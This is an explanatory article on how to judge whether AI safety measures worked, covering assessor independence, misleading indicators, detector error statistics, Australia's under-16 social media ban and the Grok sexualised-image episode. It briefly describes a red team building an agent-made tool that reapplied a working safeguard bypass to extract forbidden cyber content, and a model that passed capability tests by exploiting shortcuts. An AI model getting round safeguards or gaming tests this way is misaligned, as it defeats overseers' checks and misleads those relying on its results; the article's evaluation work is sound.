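# Judging whether a safety measure worked when the deploying organisation and outside assessors disagree

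## Stating what the measure was meant to achieve

A safety measure is anything an organisation adds to a deployed AI system to reduce a stated harm, such as a filter on what users may ask, retraining that makes the model refuse certain requests, an account ban or a software fix. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, covers a narrower class in its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, namely technical steps that developers take to stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. One product can have several measures at once. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that trains its assistant to refuse, checks the identity of new users, runs one automatic classifier over requests and another over answers,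 bans repeat offenders, pays for reports of successful attacks and patches the weaknesses every 24 hours.

The deployer is the organisation that puts the system into use and runs the safety measure. Often it also built the system. It chose the measure, holds the logs, and is usually well placed to be the first to announce that the measure works. Others then examine the same product, including outside testers, regulators and users who say it harmed them, and some of them disagree. Much of that disagreement can start before anyone collects data, because the announcement was too vague to be right or wrong.

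### Who does the assessing

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a design for a shared system for reporting flaws in AI products, places evaluators on a spectrum from in-house through contracted to independent. In a self-evaluation, the deployer assesses its own measure, using data and tests that it controls. In a contracted assessment, an outsider does the work, but the deployer selects, pays or admits that outsider on its own terms. An assessment is independent when the deployer has no control over its questions, methods or publication. Adversary-side evidence comes from people who try to defeat the measure. They may be real attackers who leave traces, or a red team, meaning people engaged to attack the measure so that its weaknesses can be measured. A red team can be in-house, contracted or independent.

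Laws provide for self-assessment more often than for independent assessment. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 136 provisions, of which 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party. The two groups overlap because some instruments offer a choice. Where these jurisdictions require outside assessment, they mostly borrow the requirement from older fields such as banking supervision and data protection.

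Calling an assessment "independent" does not settle which kind it is. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes one strand of the company's outside work as independent evaluations, in which outside teams apply their own methods to early versions of a model. These assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It offers all of them payment, which some decline, and no payment depends on the result. By the definitions above, this is contracted assessment, though the assessors are fairly free because they choose their methods. Outsiders had less freedom when OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss. OpenAI asked them to review its own experiments and recommend changes, because it reasoned that few organisations outside the large laboratories could run such experiments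 themselves.

Independence from the developer is also not enough. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions. Evaluators must be able to use their own judgement and publish without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computing power and model access. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep working over time. Kenya's AI Safety Institute had no ties to the developer but may have been unable to repeat an evaluation it helped to write. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, its staff built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran a model.

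### From activity to outcome

A deployer can look for success at three successive stages: activity, system behaviour and outcome. Activity is the easiest to count, such as two million requests blocked last quarter or 40,000 accounts banned. System behaviour is what users get from the system, and one measure of it is the number of harmful answers that still reach them. The outcome is the harm the measure was meant to reduce, whether or not anyone detected it.

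Success at one link does not guarantee success at the next. A filter may block two million requests while the users it turns away rephrase and get their answer on the second try, so activity is high but behaviour has hardly changed. (How many of the blocked requests were harmful depends on the detector's error rates.) Or the filter may stop every harmful answer, but the people who wanted those answers go to a rival assistant, so behaviour has improved but the harm continues. Low activity can also mislead. If people learn that an assistant refuses, few ask, and the filter blocks almost nothing when it is doing the most good.

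Longpre and colleagues make a related distinction between a flaw, which is a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a safety or security policy, and an incident, which is a real event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation. A tester who coaxes a forbidden answer out of a chatbot has found a flaw, which is evidence about how the chatbot behaves. Even a hundred such reports would not establish that anyone came to harm, but a deployer does not rebut them by saying it knows of no incidents.

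Inferring outcomes from behaviour requires further estimates, and Clymer and colleagues describe one way to make them. A red team tries to get a set of harmful requests answered, and the developer records how much time each member spends getting past the safeguards. These times go into an "uplift model", along with the chance that a novice succeeds in causing large-scale harm after a given amount of time and how much time novices are willing to spend, some of which the safeguards use up.

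In an invented example, a hundred novices make an attempt; fifty of them will give up after four weeks and fifty after twenty. With an unprotected assistant, each week of work adds half a percentage point to the chance of success. The impatient fifty then have a 2% chance each and the patient fifty a 10% chance, so on average six succeed. Now suppose that getting past the safeguards takes each novice eight weeks. The impatient never get through, and the patient have twelve weeks left and a 6% chance each, so the average falls to three. The eight-week delay measured by the red team therefore halves the expected harm in this example. If the novices gave up at different times, the same delay could prevent nearly all of the harm or very little of it. In practice, some of the inputs come from surveys of experts, so the final figure rests partly on judgement even where the red team's hours are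 hard data.

### Compared with what

Saying that a measure worked means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so someone has to choose which alternative to compare against and estimate its results. Here, the fall from six to three is a halving only in comparison with the same assistant running without safeguards.

Clymer and colleagues estimate risk for three situations: the developer withholds the assistant, releases it without safeguards, or releases it with them. Suppose that in the invented case, each patient novice would have had a 4% chance of success without the assistant, and the impatient ones none. Two attempts would then have succeeded with no assistant, compared with six with an unprotected one and three with a protected one. The deployer can truthfully say that its safeguards removed three quarters of the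 risk the assistant added, since they prevented three of the four extra successes. A critic can reply, also truthfully, that the launch raised the risk by half, from two successes to three. They agree on the data, but the deployer is judging the safeguards, while the critic is judging the decision to release the product with them.

Clymer and colleagues designed their model to calculate the critic's figure, the difference between releasing the protected assistant and not releasing it. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research in general should move in that direction. They say that current evaluations rely on static benchmarks, annotation and red-teaming, and that researchers should measure "harmful capability uplift", the marginal increase in a user's ability to do harm.

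The month before the launch is a weak substitute for the missing comparison. Harmful answers may become less common after a filter goes live because the company changed the model in the same week, or because the school holidays began and different people were using the product. A deployer gets a better comparison by switching the filter on in some regions before others, or by running the same test on the product with and without it. OpenAI reports that its outside cybersecurity and biosafety testers received models both with and without mitigations. It did this to probe the models' underlying capabilities, but the same arrangement lets a tester see how the mitigations change the system's behaviour, though not what effect they have in the world.

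### What a testable claim has to name

Outsiders can check a claim only if the deployer names the harm, the people or attackers concerned, the product and version, the period, the comparison, and the size of effect that counts as success. If the deployer leaves one out, assessors have to choose it themselves, and they will not all choose the same one.

It is easy to state a safety measure's aim without specifying the attacker. Clymer and colleagues define theirs as a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and they count an attempt only if the novice puts more than two weeks into it. A case in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) shows how much this matters. AISI's experts, attacking the safeguards on the company's GPT-5.5 model, used a coding agent to build software that stored a working bypass and reapplied it from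 one request to the next. The software drew out forbidden cyber content across the harmful requests that OpenAI had provided. OpenAI concedes that a test without such software might support only "a narrower claim about resistance to simpler prompting". It adds that a test that gives the attacker too large a budget may instead overstate how likely or how severe the problem is.

An outsider's finding and a deployer's denial may concern two different products with the same name. Longpre and colleagues point out that "Claude", Anthropic's assistant, covers several model families, versions and modes, which people reach through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Developers told them that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, the version, the access channel and, because laws differ, the location. Most of the twelve reporting systems in their survey collect the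 model's name but leave the other details to free text, if they collect them at all.

A claim also needs dates, because attackers learn and their number grows. The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe forecasts risk only one month ahead. They call this period arbitrary, and it represents the time the developer needs to notice and correct a rising risk.

As for size, the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* says that a test of safeguards can guide a decision about release only once someone has chosen a metric and set a threshold on it. The metric has to include a rule for what to count. OpenAI gives an example from measuring capabilities. METR, a research organisation that estimates how long a task an AI agent can complete, first estimated roughly 13 hours for GPT-5.4. Human reviewers then found that the model had succeeded on some tests by exploiting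 shortcuts. Without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours, although the model's behaviour had not changed.

OpenAI asks outside testers to state which claim their test addresses, which system and safeguards they tested, and how much effort they allowed. These requests are sensible, but a developer can also use them to dismiss an unwelcome report, so it is fair to hold the developer's own announcements to the same standard. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) did something close to this for companies' published safety policies, which new laws increasingly treat as a way to hold companies to account. They scored twelve policies on 65 weighted criteria to find out what each one commits its company to do.

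### The AI Security Institute's five steps

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* arrange the whole job in five steps, beginning with the claim.

1. State the requirements. The developer turns a rule for users into a duty on the safeguards. "Users may not use the model for malicious cyber attacks" becomes "the safeguards must prevent users from being able to do so". AISI advises adding the threat actors and any assumptions. It gives third parties no part here.

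2. Establish a plan. The developer lists its safeguards: those that keep a user of the system away from harmful behaviour, those that keep attackers off the system entirely, and those that maintain the other two over time. Third parties figure only as possible readers, and the developer may withhold commercially sensitive details from some of them.

3. Document the evidence. This can include red-team results, tests on existing sets of prompts and automated attacks. AISI calls third parties an important part of the step. They may gather evidence themselves or assess what the developer has gathered.

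4. Plan regular reassessment. New ways round the safeguards will appear, so the developer repeats its assessment and improves its techniques. AISI mentions no third party.

5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan suffice. The developer combines them into a justification, which can take the form of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. AISI sees value in showing it to relevant third parties for review and critique, and in publishing a version, redacted if necessary.

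AISI wrote these steps for misuse, where someone is attacking the system. They also apply to harms without an attacker if the developer names the people at risk instead of the threat actors.

Outsiders thus enter after the developer has set the question, and the developer keeps the final decision. In settling a dispute, their absence from the first step matters most, because a red team that tests against the developer's own requirement may find that the safeguards meet it without considering whether the requirement was worth meeting. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, similarly says that outsiders can confirm a developer's evaluations and claims, though they may also add independent methods and expertise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) goes further and would let auditors define metrics and criteria themselves instead of validating the company's chosen approach. Adan and colleagues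 call this power framework authority, which covers deciding what counts as harm, which metrics apply and how to analyse the results. They distinguish it from the lesser role of contributing tasks or data to a framework that others have set.

The deploying organisation knows what it built the measure to do, and it is unfair to fail a measure for not doing something it wasn't designed to do. That is a reason for the organisation to publish a statement of what the measure is meant to achieve before the evidence comes in, but outsiders should still be able to dispute the wording.

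### A worked example

In an invented example, a deployer announces, "Our new filter makes the assistant safer for teenagers." The deployer is referring to dieting advice. The assistant had been telling some young users to eat dangerously little, and the filter removes that advice.

| To be named | The announcement | A testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Unstated | Advice to eat dangerously little, judged by a written clinical standard |
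| People | "Teenagers" | People in the UK aged 13 to 17, whatever age their account gives |
| Product and version | "The assistant" | Version 5, in the phone app and on the website |
| Period | Unstated | 1 March to 31 August |
| Comparison | Unstated | The same version with the filter off |
| Size of effect | "Safer" | At most half as many dangerous answers per 1,000 conversations about dieting |

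Suppose the deployer publishes only the announcement, and two assessors set to work on it.

The deployer's team takes "teenagers" to mean accounts whose owners gave an age between 13 and 17, the only accounts the filter covers. The team takes "safer" to mean any clear fall in dangerous answers. It runs 1,000 test conversations about dieting on such accounts with the filter off and gets 80 dangerous answers. With the filter on, it gets 20, a cut of 75%, so the team reports that the filter works.

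A children's charity takes "teenagers" to mean everyone of that age, and counts a filter as making the assistant "safer" only if it at least halves the rate of dangerous answers. Its survey finds that six in ten of the assistant's teenage users signed up as adults, and on adult accounts the rate is still 80 per 1,000. If teenagers on both kinds of account talk about dieting equally often, the rate for all teenagers is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 56 per 1,000. That is a cut of only 30%, so the charity reports that the filter has failed.

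Neither assessor has made a mistake, and their figures agree wherever they overlap. They reached different verdicts because the wording left open both how large a fall was needed and which accounts counted. If the charity had accepted any clear fall, 30% would have been enough. If it had looked only at accounts registered to teenagers, the fall would have been 75%, more than the one half it required. The charity is right under the testable version in the table. The deployer could truthfully have made a narrower claim, about registered teenage accounts only, and parents could then have asked at once how many teenagers have such an account.

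All the figures in the example describe answers, so they don't show whether any teenager ate less, or stopped eating less. To claim an effect on eating, the deployer would have to count teenagers who cut their food to a dangerous level, using a survey or clinic records, and compare regions with and without the filter. It can reasonably make a smaller claim, as long as it writes "gives fewer dangerous answers" rather than "safer".

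## Reading the deployer's own indicators

When a deployer says that a safety measure worked, it usually relies on figures from its own systems. Outsiders have good reasons to distrust these figures but little to replace them with. The deployer sees all of its traffic, whereas testers see only the answers to their own prompts. The deployer can also follow accounts for months and notice when a banned user returns under another name. It knows which version of the model and of the filter handled each conversation, and when either changed. A tester who sends 500 harmful requests and gets 50 answers learns that the product fails on about a tenth of those requests, but only the deployer can begin to estimate how many such requests real users send in a week.

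The trouble is that every one of the usual figures can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the harm.

### Five common indicators

The number of blocked requests grows with the number of users. It also grows when the company makes its filter stricter, even if most of the extra blocks fall on harmless questions. Someone who rewords a refused question nine times before giving up adds ten blocks to the total. Reporting blocks per million requests corrects for growth in use, but not for strictness or retries. A fall is no easier to interpret, since users may have stopped asking or found wording that the filter does not recognise.

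A ban removes an account, but its owner can open another. Suppose a new account takes two minutes to open and the deployer bans each of 1,000 persistent offenders five times in a year. It would report 5,000 bans while all 1,000 offenders carried on from their sixth account. If the deployer then made accounts harder to open, the number of bans would fall even though the measure was working better. The number also jumps when moderators clear a backlog or when the deployer purges dormant accounts that a spammer registered years ago.

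Some companies report the share of known violations that they found before a user reported them, often called the proactive rate. This rate leaves out violations that nobody found. If a service has 1,000 violations, of which its detector finds 450 and users report another 50, the rate is 90%, although half the violations remain undiscovered. If the company then makes the report button harder to find and user reports fall to 10, the rate rises to 98%. The rate is even less informative for a chatbot, because usually only the user sees the conversation, and a user who wanted the harmful answer is unlikely to report it.

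A score on an internal test set can improve because the company trained the model on the test prompts or similar ones. It can also improve by chance. Suppose a model answers any difficult prompt badly 10% of the time, at random. The company runs 10,000 difficult prompts and makes a test set of the 1,000 that drew bad answers. If it ran the same model on that set again, it would get about 100 bad answers instead of 1,000, an apparent improvement of 90%. Real prompts differ in difficulty, so the real effect is smaller, but any test set built from an old model's failures makes the new model look better by comparison. The company can avoid this by running both models on prompts it chose without looking at either model's answers.

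Estimated prevalence, the share of live traffic that is harmful, comes closest to what readers want to know. OpenAI's figures on how often ChatGPT users show signs of a mental-health crisis are an example. But prevalence can fall without anyone being safer. If a company with 1,000 harmful conversations in a million launches a coding tool that adds another million harmless ones, prevalence halves. The estimate also depends on the unit, because a harm that is rare per message may be fairly common per user per year, and on the definition of harm, which companies revise. The company also still needs a detector to find the harmful conversations.

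### Enforcing and measuring with the same detector

Deployers often count harmful conversations with the same classifier that runs their filter. In an extreme case, the filter withholds every answer that scores above 0.7, and the deployer then scans the remaining answers with the same classifier and cut-off. The scan will find no harmful answers, however many users received.

The usual case is less obvious. A detector's sensitivity, Se, is the share of harmful cases that it catches, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves alone. With p for prevalence, the share of all conversations that it flags is

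f = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

where p·Se stands for the harmful conversations that it catches and (1 − p)(1 − Sp) for the harmless ones that it flags by mistake.

For example, a service might have 1,000,000 conversations a month, of which 1,000 are harmful, so p is 0.001. Its detector has a specificity of 0.999 and an initial sensitivity of 0.80. Users then learn to phrase their requests differently, and sensitivity falls to 0.40 while everything else stays the same.

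| | Before | After users change their wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful and flagged | 800 | 400 |
| Harmless but flagged | 999 | 999 |
| All flags | 1,799 | 1,399 |
| Harmful and missed | 200 | 600 |
| Share of flags that are harmful | 44% | 29% |

The amount of harm has not changed, but flags have fallen by 22% because the detector now misses three times as many harmful conversations. A deployer that watches only the flags will wrongly conclude that harm is declining. This can happen without anyone at the company cheating.

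If the deployer has people check what the detector flags, the last row of the table contains a warning, but they could easily misread it. When most flags turn out to be harmless, they are likely to conclude that the detector is too strict, and a company that loosens it will miss even more. The deployer could also mistake an improvement for a setback. If engineers retrain the detector and bring its sensitivity back to 0.80, flags rise by 29% that month.

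Epidemiologists have long had to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and they use a formula called the Rogan–Gladen correction. It is the equation above, solved for p:

p = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the first month f is 0.001799, and the correction gives 0.000799 / 0.799 = 0.001, which is the true prevalence. In the second month f is 0.001399. If the deployer knew that sensitivity had dropped to 0.40, it would get 0.000399 / 0.399 = 0.001 again. If it still uses the 0.80 it measured when it built the detector, it gets 0.000399 / 0.799, or about 0.0005, and would report that harmful conversations had halved when their number had not changed. The corrected figure looks more scientific than the raw one but is more misleading, because it turns a 22% fall in flags into an apparent 50% fall in harm.

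When harm is rare, a deployer also needs to know specificity very precisely. In the first month, a deployer that believed its specificity was 0.9985 rather than 0.999 would estimate 374 harmful conversations in the million instead of 1,000. If it believed 0.998, an error of only a tenth of a percentage point, the formula would return a negative number. Harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so a small error in the share of them wrongly flagged greatly changes the estimate. A published prevalence estimate is therefore of little use without the two error rates behind it, the date they were measured and the uncertainty in each.

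### Ways to repair the figures

The most direct remedy is for the deployer to have people read a random sample of unflagged conversations, then use the results to estimate how many cases the detector missed overall. This works even if users have invented wording that no one at the company has thought of, because any unflagged conversation could be sampled.

Reading enough unflagged conversations takes a long time, though. In the worked example, a sample of 10,000 would contain about two harmful conversations in the first month and six in the second, and a count of four could easily come from either month. A sample of 100,000 would show a clear difference, with about 20 in the first month and 60 in the second, but at one minute per conversation the reading would take nearly 1,700 hours a month. Finding nothing in a small sample is weak evidence because, as a rule of thumb, if readers find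 no harmful case among n conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n. For 10,000 conversations, that allows about 300 missed cases per million, more than the detector was missing when it worked well.

Deployers can reduce the amount of reading by sampling unevenly. They might read one in ten of the conversations that the detector almost flagged and one in a thousand of the rest, then count each harmful conversation they find as ten or a thousand. But new wording may not look suspicious to the detector at all, which would put the harmful conversations in the thinly sampled group, where each one found adds a thousand to the estimate. Capture–recapture, a method that estimates missed cases from the overlap between two separate lists, needs less reading but requires a second source of cases. Having staff read private conversations at random also reduces users' privacy, and a deployer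 that has promised some customers not to keep their data cannot sample those customers at all.

The readers should work blind. Someone who knows that the detector passed a conversation will tend to see it as harmless, and someone who knows that it dates from after the launch may expect an improvement. A good method is to mix flagged and unflagged samples from both periods, remove the dates and the detector's verdicts, and give them all to the same readers. Even blind readers make mistakes. If a reader wrongly marks one harmless conversation in a thousand as harmful, a sample of 100,000 yields about 100 false positives alongside the 20 harmful conversations, so a second reader has to independently check each one marked harmful.

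Seeding test cases is an easier way to measure sensitivity. The deployer adds conversations it knows are harmful to the stream and counts how many the detector catches. If the detector itself flagged those conversations in the past, it will catch most of them again, and the deployer will go on believing the 0.80 figure. The cases therefore have to come from another source, such as recent user complaints or a red team's latest attempts, and the deployer has to replace them as people's wording changes.

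Finally, a comparison over time needs the same written definition of harm, the same detector and the same cut-off at the start and the end. When a company has to upgrade its detector, it can run the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks and publish both series. A company that freezes its detector still needs the random sample, because freezing removes only the changes that the company itself makes. In the worked example, the detector was frozen throughout, but its figures went wrong because the users changed.

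### Accounts removed and children still online in Australia

Australia's minimum age for social media allows a rare comparison between a large count of activity and later surveys of the people that activity was supposed to affect. Since 10 December 2025, the law has required certain platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. The platforms, which are the deployers here, choose their own age checks, some of which estimate age from a selfie.

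The first figure came out in January 2026, when *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*, a release from the country's online safety regulator, eSafety, reported that the companies had removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December. Julie Inman Grant, who heads eSafety, was "very pleased" with this but thought it too early to say whether the platforms had fully complied. The government was less cautious, and the Prime Minister of Australia's *4.7 million accounts deactivated, removed or restricted* uses the same number to support the statement that the law "is working".

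Two months later the regulator, eSafety, warned in *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) against using the number to judge whether the platforms had complied. The platforms had supplied it in answer to legally enforceable notices. It counts accounts, and one child may have several across different platforms. Some accounts were inactive. Where one login covers several of a company's products, the company may have restricted access to a platform that the child had never tried to use. By early March the platforms had stopped more than 310,000 further accounts, a figure that includes attempts to open new ones. Outsiders cannot break these totals down by platform, because eSafety is keeping those figures confidential while it investigates.

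The study protocol *Evaluation of the Social Media Minimum Age on Australian Young People* gives a preliminary estimate that account deactivations would affect about 1,194,000 young people. The platforms removed nearly four accounts for each of them, so if they had found the right accounts, few children should have had any left.

The surveys found otherwise. eSafety's *Under the new age restrictions* (2026) reports a survey of 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15, conducted in January and February. According to the parents, 49.7% of the children had their own account before the law took effect and 31.3% had one at the time of the survey. About seven in ten of the children who had been on Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok still had their account. Children themselves later answered similar questions in a larger evaluation. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares the answers 803 children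 aged 10 to 15 gave just before or around the start of the law with their answers in March and April. The share with at least one account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. The share who had used such a platform in the past four weeks, with or without an account, fell from 85.9% to 81.5%.

The parents thus reported a drop of 18 percentage points and the children one of 10. The gap may be partly due to the samples covering different ages, or to some children opening new accounts between the two surveys. But the parents also had to recall the earlier situation, and eSafety acknowledges that they may not know what accounts their children have. Indeed, in the children's survey, the proportion of parents unaware that their child had recently used social media rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. The children's figures are therefore probably more reliable, although children also have reasons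 to misreport.

CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges* describes the fall in the children's survey as "around 20%". This is correct, because 10.3 points is a fifth of 52.4, but it sounds twice as large as a fall of 10.3 points. Applying the same fifth to the 1,194,000 young people in the protocol gives a fall of about 235,000 in the number with an account, compared with 4.7 million accounts removed. The two populations may not match exactly, so this gives only an order of magnitude. The numbers don't contradict each other, because a child who loses accounts on three platforms and keeps one on a fourth adds three to the platforms' count and nothing to the fall in the survey.

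*Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), a separate university study, reached a similar result. It followed 408 adolescents and found that more than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months. The researchers also compared teenagers just under 16 with those just over it, who should differ little except in whether the law covers them, and found no clear gap in daily use or time spent. The law may still have had an effect, because the sample was planned to be large enough to detect a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use and the study could have missed a much smaller one. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 and 15 while it rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16, which suggests there may have been a smaller effect. The researchers recruited partly through social media advertisements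 and their own mailing lists, so the 85% may not hold for all Australian teenagers, although it is close to eSafety's 81.5%.

That rise among older teenagers also affects how to interpret eSafety's survey, which has no comparison group. The children surveyed were several months older at the follow-up, and children tend to take up social media as they get older. Without the law, account holding might have risen, in which case the 10-point fall understates the law's effect.

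Of the many children who kept their accounts, 50.2% said that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 18.2% that it had estimated their age wrongly, and 37.1% that they had listed an age of 16 or over. eSafety mainly blames the platforms' age checks for the remaining accounts. Although it calls its evaluation independent, it has an interest in that conclusion because it enforces the law and was investigating five of the platforms at the time. It did have Stanford University's Social Media Lab and an academic advisory group review the work. Barnes and colleagues' findings support its main point, since only about two thirds of the under-16s using their own accounts reported encountering an age check.

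The parents' survey also gives a real example of a proactive rate that makes enforcement look better than it was. Of the parents whose child had lost an account, 43.6% said the platform had deactivated it, and only 1.9% said it had done so after a parent's or carer's report. On those answers, about 96% of the accounts the platforms closed were found without such a report. But most children on the main platforms other than YouTube kept their accounts, and eSafety had found that the routes for reporting under-age users were generally neither accessible nor effective.

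Judging the platforms by use alone would be unfair, because the law restricts accounts, and a third of the children were already using these services without an account of their own before it began. By March, the measure had modestly reduced account holding. The surveys cannot yet show whether it reduced harm. Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing, and eSafety considers it too early to assess the intended outcomes when so many accounts remain. Some activity may also have moved to other services, since the share of children using Pinterest, which the restrictions did not cover, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%.

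The newer figures are weaker evidence. In June 2026, AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* reported a survey by the data company Pureprofile in which 78% of under-16s were still on social media six months after the ban. A commercial survey with different questions cannot show whether use had fallen since March. Ministers kept citing the number of accounts closed. In The Straits Times' *Australia defends teen social media ban after study shows most still online*, the assistant minister Andrew Leigh responds to the July survey by saying, "We’ve had millions of accounts shut down." By October, the communications minister, Anika Wells, expected legal action against five platforms for failing to keep children off, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to sue Facebook, TikTok for alleged breaches of ban*. The government had first cited the platforms' removals as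 proof that the law worked, and was now preparing to argue in court that the platforms had not done enough.

### Questions to put to a published indicator

- Does it count people, accounts, conversations or attempts, and can one person appear in it many times?
- What is it a share of, and did that total grow or change in make-up over the period?
- Did the detector that enforces the measure also produce the figure?
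- When did someone last measure the detector's sensitivity and specificity, and did the test cases reflect how users write now?
- Has anyone read a random sample of what the detector let through, how large was it, and did the readers know what the detector had decided?
- Did the definition, the cut-off, the detector or the product change between the two dates?
- Could the figure have moved in the same way if the harm had stayed the same?

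## Retesting the deployed product from outside

Outsiders can rarely check the figures a deployer takes from its own systems, but they can test the product that users get. After a company announces a fix, anyone with an account can retest the product by sending the requests that used to get harmful answers. A retest measures behaviour rather than outcomes, but it doesn't need the deployer's logs or permission, and a small team can finish one in a few days.

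### How to run the test

The tester writes down the prompts and the scoring rule before sending anything. Otherwise, a tester who expects failures might keep rewording a request until the product fails, or decide afterwards that a borderline answer counts as a failure. The rule has to cover ambiguous cases, such as an answer that opens with a refusal and then complies, or an error message where an image should be. If the tester gives a dated copy to a third party, they can later prove that the plan didn't change.

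The tester uses ordinary accounts, opened and paid for the way a customer would, because a company can treat a known research account differently. The tester starts a new conversation for each prompt and spreads the prompts over several accounts. Some products carry over information from earlier conversations or restrict accounts that keep breaking the rules, so refusals late in a test may result from the account's history rather than the fix.

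The tester checks the app, the website, the programming interface, and the free and paid plans separately, because each can have its own filters. Some features also vary by country. If 100 prompts on each produce 5 failures in the app and 45 on the website, reporting only the 25% average would overstate the app's failure rate and understate the website's.

Chatbots can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one attempt is not enough. If a prompt draws a harmful answer one time in five, the chatbot will pass a single trial 80% of the time, but ten trials in a row only 11% of the time. Testers also need a variety of prompts, because sending twelve prompts ten times each gives good estimates for those twelve but reveals little about the thousands of others that users might write.

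The tester records the date, account type and country for each answer, along with the product version if it is displayed. Companies change products without notice, so each round should take days, not months. The scorers then rate the answers without knowing which round each came from. Some subjects need expert scorers, such as clinicians for ChatGPT's answers on mental health.

The tester keeps some prompts secret, because a company can fix the published ones without fixing the problem. Including harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones also helps, since a product that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. These tests only measure what happens when people simply ask, so a different kind of test is needed to find out how well a safety measure resists determined attackers.

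### Using the same prompts before and after

Suppose a tester sends 120 prompts before a fix and gets 40 harmful answers. After the fix, the same 120 prompts get 28.

| | Harmful after | Safe after |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful before** | 20 | 20 |
| **Safe before** | 8 | 72 |

The fix seems to have cured 20 prompts, while 8 others newly fail. The remaining 92 gave the same result both times, so they carry no information about the direction of any change. If the fix had done nothing and the 28 changes were only random variation, each would be as likely to go one way as the other, and the tester would expect about 14 of each. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, measures how far the actual split is from an even one:

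(20 − 8)² / (20 + 8) = 144 / 28 = 5.1

A value this high gives a p-value of about 0.02. That means a split at least this uneven would turn up about one time in fifty if the fix had no effect. (An exact calculation, which is safer with so few changes, gives about 0.04.)

If the tester ignored the pairing and compared 40 out of 120 with 28 out of 120 as separate samples, the p-value would be just under 0.09, and the same answers would not show an improvement at the usual cut-off of 0.05. This calculation is weaker because it has to allow for one set of prompts being harder than the other, which cannot happen when both rounds use the same prompts.

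A tester who wrote new prompts for the second round would have to use the weaker calculation, and might also write easier prompts without noticing. Rerunning only the 40 failures would be worse, because it would miss the 8 new ones and exaggerate the improvement, as any test set built from old failures does.

Results on the secret prompts can change the verdict. Suppose the tester had published 60 of the 120 prompts after the first round and kept the other 60 secret, and that each half had produced 20 failures. If the published half now produces 10 failures and the secret half 18, then 10 of the 12 fewer failures are on prompts the company could have read. The overall improvement is still statistically significant, but users who write their own requests are hardly any safer.

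### Grok after the restrictions of January 2026

In late December 2025, people on Elon Musk's social network X began using Grok, a chatbot made by his company xAI, to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised images. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) estimates that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and that at least 41% of them were sexualised images of women.

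People can reach Grok in three ways. The dates in the table are those the companies gave to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, which published its findings in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026).

| Surface | Who sees the images | When the companies say they blocked sexualised images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| The @Grok account, which replies to posts on X | Anyone who can see the thread | 8 January |
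| Grok on X, a chatbot inside the network | The user, and anyone with a link the user shares | 14 January |
| Standalone Grok, a separate app and website | The user, and anyone with a link the user shares | 14 January |

According to *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026), X publicly announced on 14 January that it had stopped "the Grok account" from editing images of real people in revealing clothing for all users, including paying subscribers. In places where such images are illegal, it also blocked all users from generating them through the account or through Grok on X. X had already limited image generation through the account to paying subscribers. The announcement did not make clear whether the standalone product was covered, so outsiders could not tell whether a failure there would break X's promise.

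The public account did improve. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the European non-profit AI Forensics, found people in minimal attire in 53% of 20,000 images that the account generated between 25 December and 1 January. In a second sample, from 13 and 14 January, the share was below 10%. That sample comes from before or around the announcement, so the measures of 8 January are the likelier cause. The fall may also partly reflect a change in who was using the feature. Verified users made 22% of the images before X restricted the feature to subscribers, and virtually all of them afterwards. Either the filter or the paywall would have helped the people in the photographs, but testing fixed prompts from the same paid account on both dates would have separated their effects.

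Shortly after the announcement, *The Guardian*'s reporters uploaded photographs of fully clothed, real women to Grok Imagine, the standalone product's image tool. Diciu reports in *Elon Musk's X still allows users to share sexual images* that they obtained sexualised video clips and could post them on X with no sign of moderation. These few successes can't establish how often the tool fails, but they show that restricting one surface did not keep such material off X when another surface could still produce it.

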